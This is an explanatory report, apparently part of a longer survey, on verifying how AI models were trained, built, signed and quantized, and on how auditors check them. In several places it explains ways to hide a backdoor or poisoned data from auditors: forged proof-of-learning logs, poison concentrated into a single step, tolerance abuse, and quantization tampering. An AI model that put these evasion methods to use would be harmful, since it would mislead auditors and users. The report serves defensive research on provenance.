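Training libraries depend on ordinary compilers, and DDC applies directly to some of them. Much of PyTorch is C++ code, which developers commonly compile with GCC or Clang. Both compilers are open source and compile themselves, so either could in principle carry Thompson's backdoor, and an auditor can test either with DDC. Wheeler did this for GCC in his dissertation. Clang is an imperfect choice of unrelated compiler for testing GCC, because its developers originally compiled it with GCC. A compiler from Guix's bootstrap chain is less exposed to this problem.

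Most of the software above the C++ compiler in the stack doesn't compile itself. A machine-learning compiler such as TVM translates models, not its own source, so an auditor with a clean C++ compiler only has to rebuild it and compare the result with the published binary. This requires no new method, but thousands of packages must build reproducibly.

Outsiders cannot apply DDC to Nvidia's software because the company's matrix library and parts of the compiler for its chips are closed source. Nvidia could apply DDC itself or publish the source so that others could.

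A replay could avoid this problem. If a run on Nvidia chips and a replay on an ordinary processor give the same bits, Nvidia's compiler, driver and hardware probably added nothing to the run, because the replay used none of them. The auditor would not need Nvidia's source code, but she would need a library for the ordinary processor that she could read, compiled with a C++ compiler that had passed DDC. For a model like Open-1B, somebody still has to write that library.

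## Can a training run be checked without repeating all of it?

Replaying all of Open-1B's training would take one H100 chip more than two years, and Open-1B is a small model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run with much less work. In some methods the auditor replays only part of the run, and in others the trainer supplies evidence that is quick to check. The methods differ mainly in what the auditor must have and how small a cheat she can detect.

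### Proof-of-learning

The first widely discussed method, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), was meant to let the owner of a stolen model show that she had trained it. It was also meant to let a developer who rents other people's computers check that they did the work properly. Neither purpose involved backdoors.

During training, the trainer keeps a log that contains:

- the weights after every k steps, where k might be 100;
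- a list of the training examples each step used, with a hash of those examples;
- the settings for each step.

An auditor who receives the log does the following:

1. She checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, she runs a statistical test of whether they fit the declared distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a log of its own.
2. For each pass through the data, she measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the few largest moves.
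3. For each of these, she loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps on the logged examples and compares her result with the later checkpoint.
4. She accepts the log if the distance between the two is never more than a tolerance, δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because corrections in an honest run tend to be small, while a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump. The trainer's main burden is storage. One checkpoint of Open-1B, including the optimizer state, takes about 16 GB, so saving one after every step would take 1.3 petabytes, and saving one every 100 steps would take about 13 terabytes.

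The test of the starting weights is weaker than it looks, since it would pass the tampered random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

### How a forged log passes

The auditor needs a tolerance because even an honest replay on ordinary chips rarely gives the same bits. Zhang and colleagues soon showed how to exploit that tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, then found worse attacks (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022).

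Suppose a thief has stolen a copy of the one-weight model, whose training rule subtracts 0.1 × 2x(wx − y) from the weight w at each step. The stolen copy's weight is 3, and the auditor accepts differences of up to 0.1. The thief writes a log in which the weight starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 per step until it reaches 3. He lists training examples whose input x is 0, so the rule subtracts 0 whatever the weight is. When the auditor replays the first step, she gets 1 while the log has 1.05, which is within her tolerance. All 40 steps pass, although the thief never trained anything.

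Zhang's attack did much the same with real networks. It drew a straight line from a chosen starting point to the stolen weights, then altered training images until training on them barely changed the weights. Fang and colleagues found that the attack worked only when the auditor's settings were loose, allowing the model to differ by 10% after 100 steps. It failed when they allowed only 1% after 10 steps. Their own attacks work whatever settings the auditor chooses, and need a fraction of the computation that Zhang's does.

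One attack works against an auditor who checks only the largest weight changes in the training log. The forger arranges the log so that those changes are valid, and the auditor uses all her checks on them and never looks at the rest.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a better tolerance, which shrinks with the size of the correction. In the example, the replayed correction is 0, so the auditor would allow no difference and would reject the thief's log. The new tolerance stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop new attacks, and concluded that a provable version would need a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

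These forgers want to save computing, but someone planting a backdoor is willing to do the whole run and needs to hide only a small change, so a tolerance is even more useful to him. Suppose honest rounding shifts each of Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights by a tiny amount ε, and the auditor measures distance in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. She then has to tolerate a distance of at least ε × √1,610,000,000, or about 40,000ε. The attacker can stay within that limit while moving one weight 40,000 times as far as rounding would, or a thousand chosen weights about 1,270 times as far. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes more generally that a distance reduces a huge number of dimensions to one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the threshold. The attacker can also use the full tolerance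 again in each replayed segment, since each replay starts from the logged weights.

The log may also misstate the data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes "forgeability", which means replacing some training examples with others that produce almost the same corrections. Where this is possible, a trainer could use one set of examples and log another, and every replay would stay within the tolerance. This is probably the most serious flaw for provenance, because the log is supposed to establish what the model learned from. Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof-of-learning is not robust enough to give sufficient guarantees.

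### Proof-of-training-data

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test that relies on what a model remembers. For a while after training on a piece of text, a language model is unusually good at predicting it. The trainer hands over the checkpoints and the training data in the order he says he used it, and the auditor measures how well each checkpoint predicts each part of the data. Suppose the trainer declares that a batch of news articles came between checkpoints 49 and 50. Checkpoint 50 should then predict those articles noticeably better than checkpoint 49 does, and the improvement should be larger than on other text.

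The auditor only has to run the model, which takes much less compute than training it. Rounding differences hardly matter, because the effect she is measuring is far larger.

The test gives good evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but very little that the trainer used nothing else. If the trainer adds a few hundred poisoned documents, the model still remembers all the declared ones. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method and found that it could not reliably detect added data. They are promoting a competing system, but the reason they give is convincing even without the experiment. Donaghy and colleagues object to the test on similar grounds, since a few data points can be enough to create a backdoor.

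### Recording the rounding

An auditor doesn't need to allow for numerical differences if an honest replay gives exactly the same bits. Gensyn achieved this for Open-1B by making every chip do the same arithmetic. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) let the chips' results differ but remove the differences before they can grow.

Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on different kinds of Nvidia chip. In their method, the trainer calculates with more digits than needed and rounds each intermediate result to a shorter format. Two chips that disagree only in the extra digits will usually round to the same number, unless the results are close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's chip gets 2.34499 and the auditor's gets 2.34501, rounding to two decimal places gives 2.34 and 2.35. The trainer therefore records which way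 each close case was rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way, so both start the next operation from the same number.

A dishonest trainer can still choose how to round the close cases. The auditor can limit this by following the record only when her own unrounded result is near a boundary, which keeps him from shifting any number by more than one rounding step. But he gets a great many such choices. The record is also large, and Badash and colleagues, who include two of the three inventors, say that storing it is expensive for the trainer. Their own Hawkeye simulator doesn't need a record. Recorded rounding also doesn't shorten the replay, because the auditor still has to repeat every step she wants to check.

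### Settling a dispute over one operation

Refereed delegation moves the repetition to somebody else. In *Verde*, the protocol by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, a client gives the same job to more than one computer operator. If two operators return weights with the same hash, the client accepts them. If the hashes differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong:

1. The referee asks both operators for the hash of their weights halfway through the run. If the two hashes match, the operators first disagreed in the second half. If not, they disagreed in the first half.
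2. He halves the remaining stretch again, and keeps going. For a run of 80,957 steps, 17 questions are enough to find the first step on which the operators disagree.
3. He does the same with the operations inside that step, comparing hashes of their results. A step made up of a million operations would need about 20 more questions.
4. The operators agree on the inputs to the last remaining operation and disagree only about its result. The referee performs that operation himself.

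The referee needs the training recipe to know which operation and which data belong at the disputed point, but doesn't need a cluster. The method works only if every operation has exactly one correct result, which RepOps is designed to ensure.

It also requires at least one operator to be honest. If both collude, or run the same infected software, their hashes agree and nobody calls the referee. Somebody has to pay for at least two full runs in slow, reproducible arithmetic, which is no cheaper than an ordinary replay.

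Once one person has found a fault in a training run, others can check it without repeating the whole run. If an auditor replays step 41,327 of Open-1B and gets a different hash from the published one, she can hand out the weights and optimizer state from just before that step. Anyone can confirm these against the published hash for step 41,326, then replay the disputed step on one chip in about 15 minutes to see whether she is right, without relying on her reputation.

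### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a training run without repeating any of it. The trainer produces a cryptographic file, the proof, showing that he carried out the declared calculation correctly. Checking the proof takes far less work than the calculation, and forging one would require breaking the cryptography. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else, so the training data can stay secret. The auditor needs only the proof and a fixed reference to the data and recipe, such as their hashes.

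The trainer has to do all this work, expressing the corrections to the weights in a form the proof system can handle and then doing cryptographic work on top of the ordinary arithmetic. Liu and Sharma cite a system by Sun and colleagues that proves each training step in less than a second for a model with 10 million weights. Open-1B has 161 times as many. If proving time grew only with the number of weights, each step would take up to 2.7 minutes to prove, compared with about 28 seconds to train, and proving the whole run would take up to five months. Proving would probably take much longer, because the work also grows with the amount of data in a step, and most of Open-1B's steps contain 4.7 million tokens.

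Zingg and colleagues judge these proofs too expensive to be practical for the model's creator. Existing systems also tend to work for only one kind of model or training method. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang assert in the title of a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

A cheater cannot alter the calculation itself, so they have to tamper with its inputs, such as the declared data or the random numbers.

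### How many steps are enough?

Most auditors will be able to replay only a sample. Open-1B's run had 80,957 steps. If the trainer secretly altered one of them, an auditor who replays a random 1% has a 1% chance of finding it.

In general, let n be the number of steps, m the number the trainer altered and k the number the auditor replays. If she chooses at random, her chance of hitting at least one altered step is

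1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/n)^m

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The approximation treats each altered step as having its own chance, 1 − k/n, of escaping. With a 1% sample, the auditor finds ten altered steps about 10% of the time, 100 about 63% of the time, and 1,000 almost always.

Turning the formula around gives the work she needs for a 95% chance of success:

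| Steps the trainer altered | Steps to replay | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 21,000 | 7 months |
| 100 | 2,400 | 25 days |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2.5 days |
| 8,100 (a tenth of the run) | 29 | 7 hours |

Sampling therefore works well against wholesale fraud, because a company that trained on a secret dataset throughout would fail on the first step anyone replayed. But a backdoor needs very little data: 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each would fill only about a ninth of a typical Open-1B step. A 1% sample of steps would expose the attacker more than 99% of the time if he scattered the documents over 500 steps, but only 1% of the time if he put them all into one. He will prefer one step if the backdoor survives the rest of training, and only a replay of practically the whole run can rule that out.

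The times in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that the auditor can start at any step, whereas Gensyn's checkpoints are 100 steps apart. If she replays only the steps that follow a checkpoint, the attacker will alter the others. Replaying complete stretches from one checkpoint to the next makes more sense, but it gives the attacker a reason to bunch his changes. If he alters 100 steps in a row between two checkpoints, a 1% sample of the stretches finds them 1% of the time instead of 63%.

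If many auditors share the work, as Gensyn hopes, they should divide the steps among themselves rather than choose at random. If they chose at random and did 80,957 replays in all, as many as there are steps, they would still have a 37% chance of missing any particular step. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 4.6 times as many replays as there are steps. Reports of a match are also worth less than reports of a mismatch, which others can check, because the expected hash is public and a volunteer can claim a match without running anything.

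### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have the trainer's own machines do the sampling while the model trains. Their main concern is scientific papers, whose reviewers can't afford to repeat large training runs, but the same evidence bears on provenance. A recording program runs beside the training code and does the following at each step:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights and of the optimizer state, and a hash of the data for the step.
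2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It calculates a random-looking number from these records and a secret. If the number falls in the lowest 1%, it runs the step again from the same starting point, using the declared update program, and compares the results.
4. It signs the records, links them to those of the previous step, and replaces the signing key.

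The trainer has to commit to a result before he can know whether the program will check it. Because the secret changes, he can't try slightly different versions of a step until one escapes checking.

The result is a long signed record that an outsider can check on an ordinary processor. She confirms that the signatures are valid, that each step begins where the previous one ended, that the replays happened when they should have, and that the final weights match the record. She needs the starting state, the final weights and a hash of the update program, but neither the training code nor the data. She can also look for a suspect passage of text, because the record includes hashes of short stretches of the training data. Liu and Sharma say that this can show that a passage was absent as well as present.

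Hashing billions of weights at every step is slow, as Gensyn found. Liu and Sharma's program instead computes a fingerprint, a much smaller set of numbers that each combine many weights in fixed random proportions. Suppose a row has three weights and its fingerprint is (2a + 3b + 6c)/7. Changing a alone changes the fingerprint, so to hide the change an attacker has to adjust a second weight, for example by raising a by 3 and lowering b by 2. With 100 such numbers for each row, he would have to change at least 101 weights in any row he touched, which makes the change easier to find when the program checks individual weights. In a test on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma tried to train in harmful changes that the fingerprint would miss, and it exposed all of them. The comparison does allow a difference of about one part in 100,000 for rounding.

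Liu and Sharma found that, at a 1% checking rate, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two chips. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full run. Gensyn's run, by comparison, was 6.7 times slower than ordinary training. Most of the difference comes from the system replaying each step on the machines that first ran it, so results never have to match across different kinds of chip.

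They describe detection of poisoning as near-certain, which is fair for their tests, where the altered data was spread evenly over the run. If only one step is altered, checking 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of detecting it, and the guaranteed chance is lower still if the attacker has made the change cancel out in the fingerprint. They also argue that an attacker who kept restarting the run would need about 100 attempts to get one past the checks. That is right for an attacker who alters about 460 steps, but one who alters a single step would succeed on the first attempt 99% of the time. Replaying every step would close this gap, but the trainer would have to do all the work twice.

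People will believe the record only if they trust the recording program, which runs on a computer controlled by the person under suspicion. Liu and Sharma distribute the program in scrambled form and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it. They have not had it professionally audited. In their test, an AI agent based on the model Kimi K3 failed to produce a false record in eight hours, which is weak evidence about what a determined company could do. A trainer who extracted the program's signing keys could sign any record. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume a stronger arrangement, such as running the program inside a system that produces cryptographic proofs of its own work. Trusted hardware, which is meant to keep such keys from the machine's owner, is another possibility.

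### The methods compared

| Method | Tolerance | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the auditor | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | A distance between weights | Storing checkpoints | Replaying selected stretches | Small image classifiers |
| Proof-of-training-data | Statistical | Storing checkpoints | Running checkpoints on the declared data | Language models of about 100 million weights |
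| Recorded rounding | None, except the trainer's choice in close cases | Extra precision and a large record | Replaying every step she wants to check | 117 million weights |
| Refereed delegation | None | At least two full runs in reproducible arithmetic | A few dozen hash comparisons and one operation | No dispute at scale, but RepOps trained a model of 1.61 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None | Up to a second per step at 10 million weights, and far more for large models | Checking a short proof | About 10 million weights |
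| Sampled exact replay (Open-1B) | None | 6.7 times the training time | About 15 minutes per step on one H100 | 1.61 billion weights |
| Training Witnesses | About one part in 100,000 in the fingerprint | Up to 1.19 times the training time | Reading the record on an ordinary processor | 2.02 billion weights, for a small part of a run |

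## What do signatures and hardware attestations vouch for?

The record that Liu and Sharma's program keeps during training is only as trustworthy as the program and its signing keys. Most of the provenance that software users rely on works the same way. Someone signs a statement about how a file was made, and the user checks the signature without repeating the work. What she learns depends on who signed and whether the signer could know that the statement was true.

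### Signed software

To sign software, every developer used to have to create a private key, guard it for years and get the public key to users. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of this work. According to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a developer logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that account. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021, and the main registries for Python, Java and JavaScript packages have adopted it.

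Sigstore also records signatures in Rekor, a public append-only log. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can sign a malicious file, but the signature stays in the log, where the developer can find it.

Two further standards cover a file's origin, which a signature alone does not. In-toto defines a signed statement that identifies a file by its hash and attaches claims to it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a claim about a build should contain, including the source, the tools and the build service, and grades builds by how hard that claim would be to forge.

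| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signature | Someone in control of the named account signed this exact file | A thief controlled the account, or the owner signed a bad file |
| Entry in the public log | Nobody can quietly withdraw the signature | Nobody may be watching the log |
| In-toto statement | The signer made this claim about this exact file | The claim may be false |
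| SLSA build level 1 | The maker has described the build | The description may be incomplete or false |
| SLSA build level 2 | A hosted build service wrote and signed the description | A malicious build step may have interfered with it |
| SLSA build level 3 | The service kept its signing key, and other people's builds, out of reach of the build steps | The source, a dependency, the compiler or the service itself may be corrupt |

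Arko and Asad (2026) point out in *Kettle* that release logs, signed checksums and provenance documents by themselves prove only that some system made a statement. A build service signs whatever its build produces, so intruders who get inside the build, as they did at SolarWinds, get a valid signature too.

### Signed models

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Publishers can sign through Sigstore or with their own key or certificate.

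Few publishers are known to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs models in its Granite family, and users check the signatures against a named IBM address. OpenSSF reports that it has built the standard into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

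A valid signature doesn't show what data a model was trained on, what code trained it, or even whether the signer trained it. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a page showing Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. By signing, NVIDIA can vouch for the copy in its catalogue, but it has no first-hand knowledge of how Meta made the original.

Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware. Investigators could hold a publisher to these details, but the details would still be the publisher's own claims. Signing also does little to stop a stranger from uploading a bad model under his own name, since he can sign it himself. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them.

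### A processor that signs what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor seals off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. Current server processors from Intel and AMD can seal off a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Arko and Asad describe how this produces evidence:

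1. Before the virtual machine starts, a security processor on the chip hashes the software that it will run. This hash is the measurement.
2. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so other software on the computer can't read it, and the hardware detects attempts to change it.
3. The program inside hashes its inputs, does its work and hashes the results.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the program's hashes, with a key certified by the chip maker.
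5. An outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with the one she expects.

The last step works only if she knows which measurement an honest program should have.

### Attested builds

Software engineers have already proposed accepting this kind of evidence in place of a rebuild. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that rebuilding requires access to the whole toolchain, an environment that gives the same result every time, and about as much computing as the original build. Someone checking an attested build needs none of these.

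Hugenroth, Lins, Mayrhofer and Beresford designed such a system for hardware from Intel, AMD and Amazon. According to Arko and Asad's summary, a small recording program inside the protected machine hashes the source, starts the build in a sandbox, hashes the finished file and has the hardware sign both hashes. The build needs a sandbox because it can run any code the project's developers wrote, including code that attacks the recording program.

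Somebody still has to check the recorder. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended making its first copy with a reproducible build but left that for later. Arko and Asad, who work for a company that develops a rival tool, say that their tool is built reproducibly. A user can rebuild its virtual machine from public source and confirm that the measurement matches the published one. *Attestable Audit* (2026) accepts a weaker alternative, in which the builder's makers publish only its binary. The measurement then shows that everybody got the same builder, but a user who can't read the binary still has Thompson's problem.

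An attested build doesn't solve the problem of an infected compiler either. The compiler is one of the recorded inputs, so the report would correctly identify the copy used but not reveal the infection. Arko and Asad say that attestation does not show that the source is safe or that the compiler is correct. Its advantage is that it works for builds whose output differs each time and for source code that the owner wants to keep secret.

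### Attested training

This method seems well suited to training, because bitwise reproducibility is expensive and few people could afford a second run. But the largest demonstrations are small. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor together with an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip that can attest to its own configuration. They trained GPT-2 (124 million weights) from scratch and used LoRA to fine-tune models of up to 8 billion weights.

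Their program hashes the training settings, the data and the finished weights, and the processor signs the result. Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a document after the program had hashed it, so the program hashes each record as it reads it. Training reads records in a random order, so the program combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the program keeps only the remainder after dividing their product by 11. The product is 105, so the remainder is 6. If someone replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the remainder becomes 7. The real system uses a 2,048-bit number in place of 11, and hashes each record together with its position so that nobody can shuffle the records unnoticed.

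The extra time depends on how much other work there is:

| Operation | Protected machine alone | With hashing and attestation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 1% of a collection of books | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on the full collection | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantizing the same model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
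| Answering one prompt with the same model | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |

These figures leave out the overhead of the protection itself, because Chantasantitam and colleagues used the same protected machine as their baseline, not an ordinary one. The GPT-2 run also trained a model with one-thirteenth as many weights as Open-1B, and it used a single graphics chip. The researchers leave training across many machines for future work, including how to handle corrupt ones.

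Older protected hardware usually covers only the main processor, which is far too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore leaves the heavy calculation to an ordinary graphics chip and has the protected processor redo a random sample of it. As with any sampling check, a single altered calculation would probably go undetected. The protected processor also generates the random numbers for the run, which helps against the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues because the trainer can no longer choose them. The trainer could still repeat the run and publish the version he likes best.

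### How the hardware can fail

The signed measurement describes the software as it started. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, warn that an attacker who exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch could replace the weights after the program hashed them, and the report would still look normal. They built a monitor that checks the program's writes to memory as it runs. With the monitor running, requests to two small classifiers took 1.07 and 2.13 times as long on average. They did not test it on language model training.

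Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secret keys from the hardware through side channels, inferring them from traces such as timing. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used a device on the connection between processor and memory to obtain the keys that sign Intel's reports, and anyone with such a key can sign a false report. Neither Kettle nor PAL*M is designed to defend against physical attacks.

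That exclusion is reasonable for someone who rents computers in a distant data centre. It is much harder to justify for training, because a large developer may own the machines and is also the party under suspicion. Attested training is therefore better evidence when another company houses the hardware, since the developer would need that company's help to tamper with it.

Zingg and colleagues object that attested training "only shifts the trust" to whoever vouches for the hardware, usually the chip maker. They are right, but the shift can be worthwhile. A chip maker has less reason than a model's developer to plant a backdoor in that particular model, and a false report would put its whole business at risk. However, one flaw in a widely used chip casts doubt on every report from it. In PAL*M, users have to trust both Intel and Nvidia. Nvidia also publishes models, so it would be both chip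 maker and developer for its own models. The security processor also depends on firmware that users can't inspect, which is close to the level where Thompson said a planted bug would be hardest to find.

### Quantization

Most people who run a model on their own computer use a quantized copy, in which someone has rounded the developer's released weights to fewer bits to save memory. Suppose a block of four weights is 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.28. A program can store the whole numbers 7, −3, 2 and 6 with one shared scale of 0.044, then multiply them by the scale to get 0.308, −0.132, 0.088 and 0.264. Each whole number fits in 4 bits, while each original weight typically takes 16.

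Quantization is the step in a model's life that most resembles compiling. Someone other than the developer often does it, and it takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so a third party has the computing resources to repeat it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether users of popular quantized models could do so.

They took the 200 most downloaded collections of files in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, from Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no usable weights. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, meaning which compiler produced the quantizing program, for what type of processor and with which settings. GGUF has no field for this information. For 148, the full-precision weights and the other data needed to repeat the quantization appeared to be publicly available. For 19, the description gave the release of llama.cpp,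 the program that did the quantizing.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They matched one file using only the published description. After they supplied two missing facts, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Apple chip.

- The quantizing program's compiler settings decide whether it uses fused multiply-adds. The program tries many scales for each block and keeps the best one. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can decide between them, and the stored numbers change.
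- The description says only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard recipe. For the newer models, the publisher had departed from it and kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The finished file shows which parts, but the standard recipe would not reproduce them.

The one file that failed on both machines came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on. None of six different builds reproduced it. In a further test, on a quantized model from IBM's Granite family, the researchers reproduced both files once they had the recipe.

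Popular Python packages are also hard to reproduce when the build instructions are incomplete. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, White and colleagues rebuilt them with two tools that infer the instructions automatically. Only 15.4% of the packages rebuilt with one tool and 19.1% with the other were identical to the published ones.

Before quantizing a model, publishers often run it on sample text to find out which weights matter most, and the resulting file guides the choice of scales. When Liu and Tsai repeated this calculation with the same text and the same release, none of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, but using their version of the file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. An auditor therefore needs the publisher's own copy.

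### Why close is not good enough

An auditor who accepts a quantized file that differs only slightly from her own rebuild could miss deliberate tampering. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could make about two million small random changes without exceeding the differences between untampered builds. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, the researchers made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

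Exact agreement looks achievable. With fused multiply-adds switched off, the Apple and PC builds produced identical files for all four formats tested, up from one under default settings. The change made no measurable difference to how accurately the model predicted text. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made it the default.

### A manifest for quantized models

The person who quantizes a model can sign the result, but he can sign a tampered file just as easily, and the developer's signature covers only the original weights. Liu and Tsai propose that he sign a manifest of everything that went into the file:

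- a hash of the full-precision weights;
- the exact recipe for each part of the model;
- the file of importance values, identified by its hash;
- the release of the quantizing program, its compiler settings and the type of processor;
- the tokenizer, the template for chat messages and other data that come with the weights.

Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log like Sigstore's, and ordinary users would only look up the results. This is Debian's arrangement applied to weights. Liu and Tsai say that the signing tools and the log already exist, and that their contribution is the list. None of the standards they examined requires the importance file or describes the build environment in enough detail to recreate it. SLSA has general fields that could hold both, so stricter rules for using it might be enough.

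The manifest would reveal tampering during quantization, but not an attack in which a developer prepares full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantizes them. Other researchers have demonstrated this attack. Someone who rebuilt the quantized file honestly would reproduce the bad file exactly. A carefully chosen importance file would go undetected for the same reason.

Liu and Tsai tested only quantization on ordinary processors. They suggest that methods designed for graphics chips, which may not give identical results, will need attestation instead. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested quantization with one such method, AWQ, and it took 5% longer than without attestation.

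### Conversion and merging

Before quantizing a model, people usually convert the developer's files to another format. Cesarano and Monperrus say that conversion, unlike training, typically gives identical results from identical inputs. Liu and Tsai checked this for one model by converting the developer's release twice on their own machine. Both times they got exactly the full-precision file that the publisher had used. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different accompanying data, so the manifest should record the converter's version.

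Merging combines two or more trained models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. It takes only a short calculation and no further training, so it should be about as repeatable as quantization if the order of addition is fixed. This is an inference from how merging works, since neither group measured its repeatability.

The records are the harder part. A merged model has several parents, often from different organisations, and Cesarano and Monperrus say that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this lineage. That seems too strong for a single merge, because SLSA's list of inputs can name more than one file. But each parent may itself be a merged or fine-tuned model whose maker kept no records, or its owner may have deleted it. Even an auditor who repeated the last merge exactly might then not know what the parents had learned.
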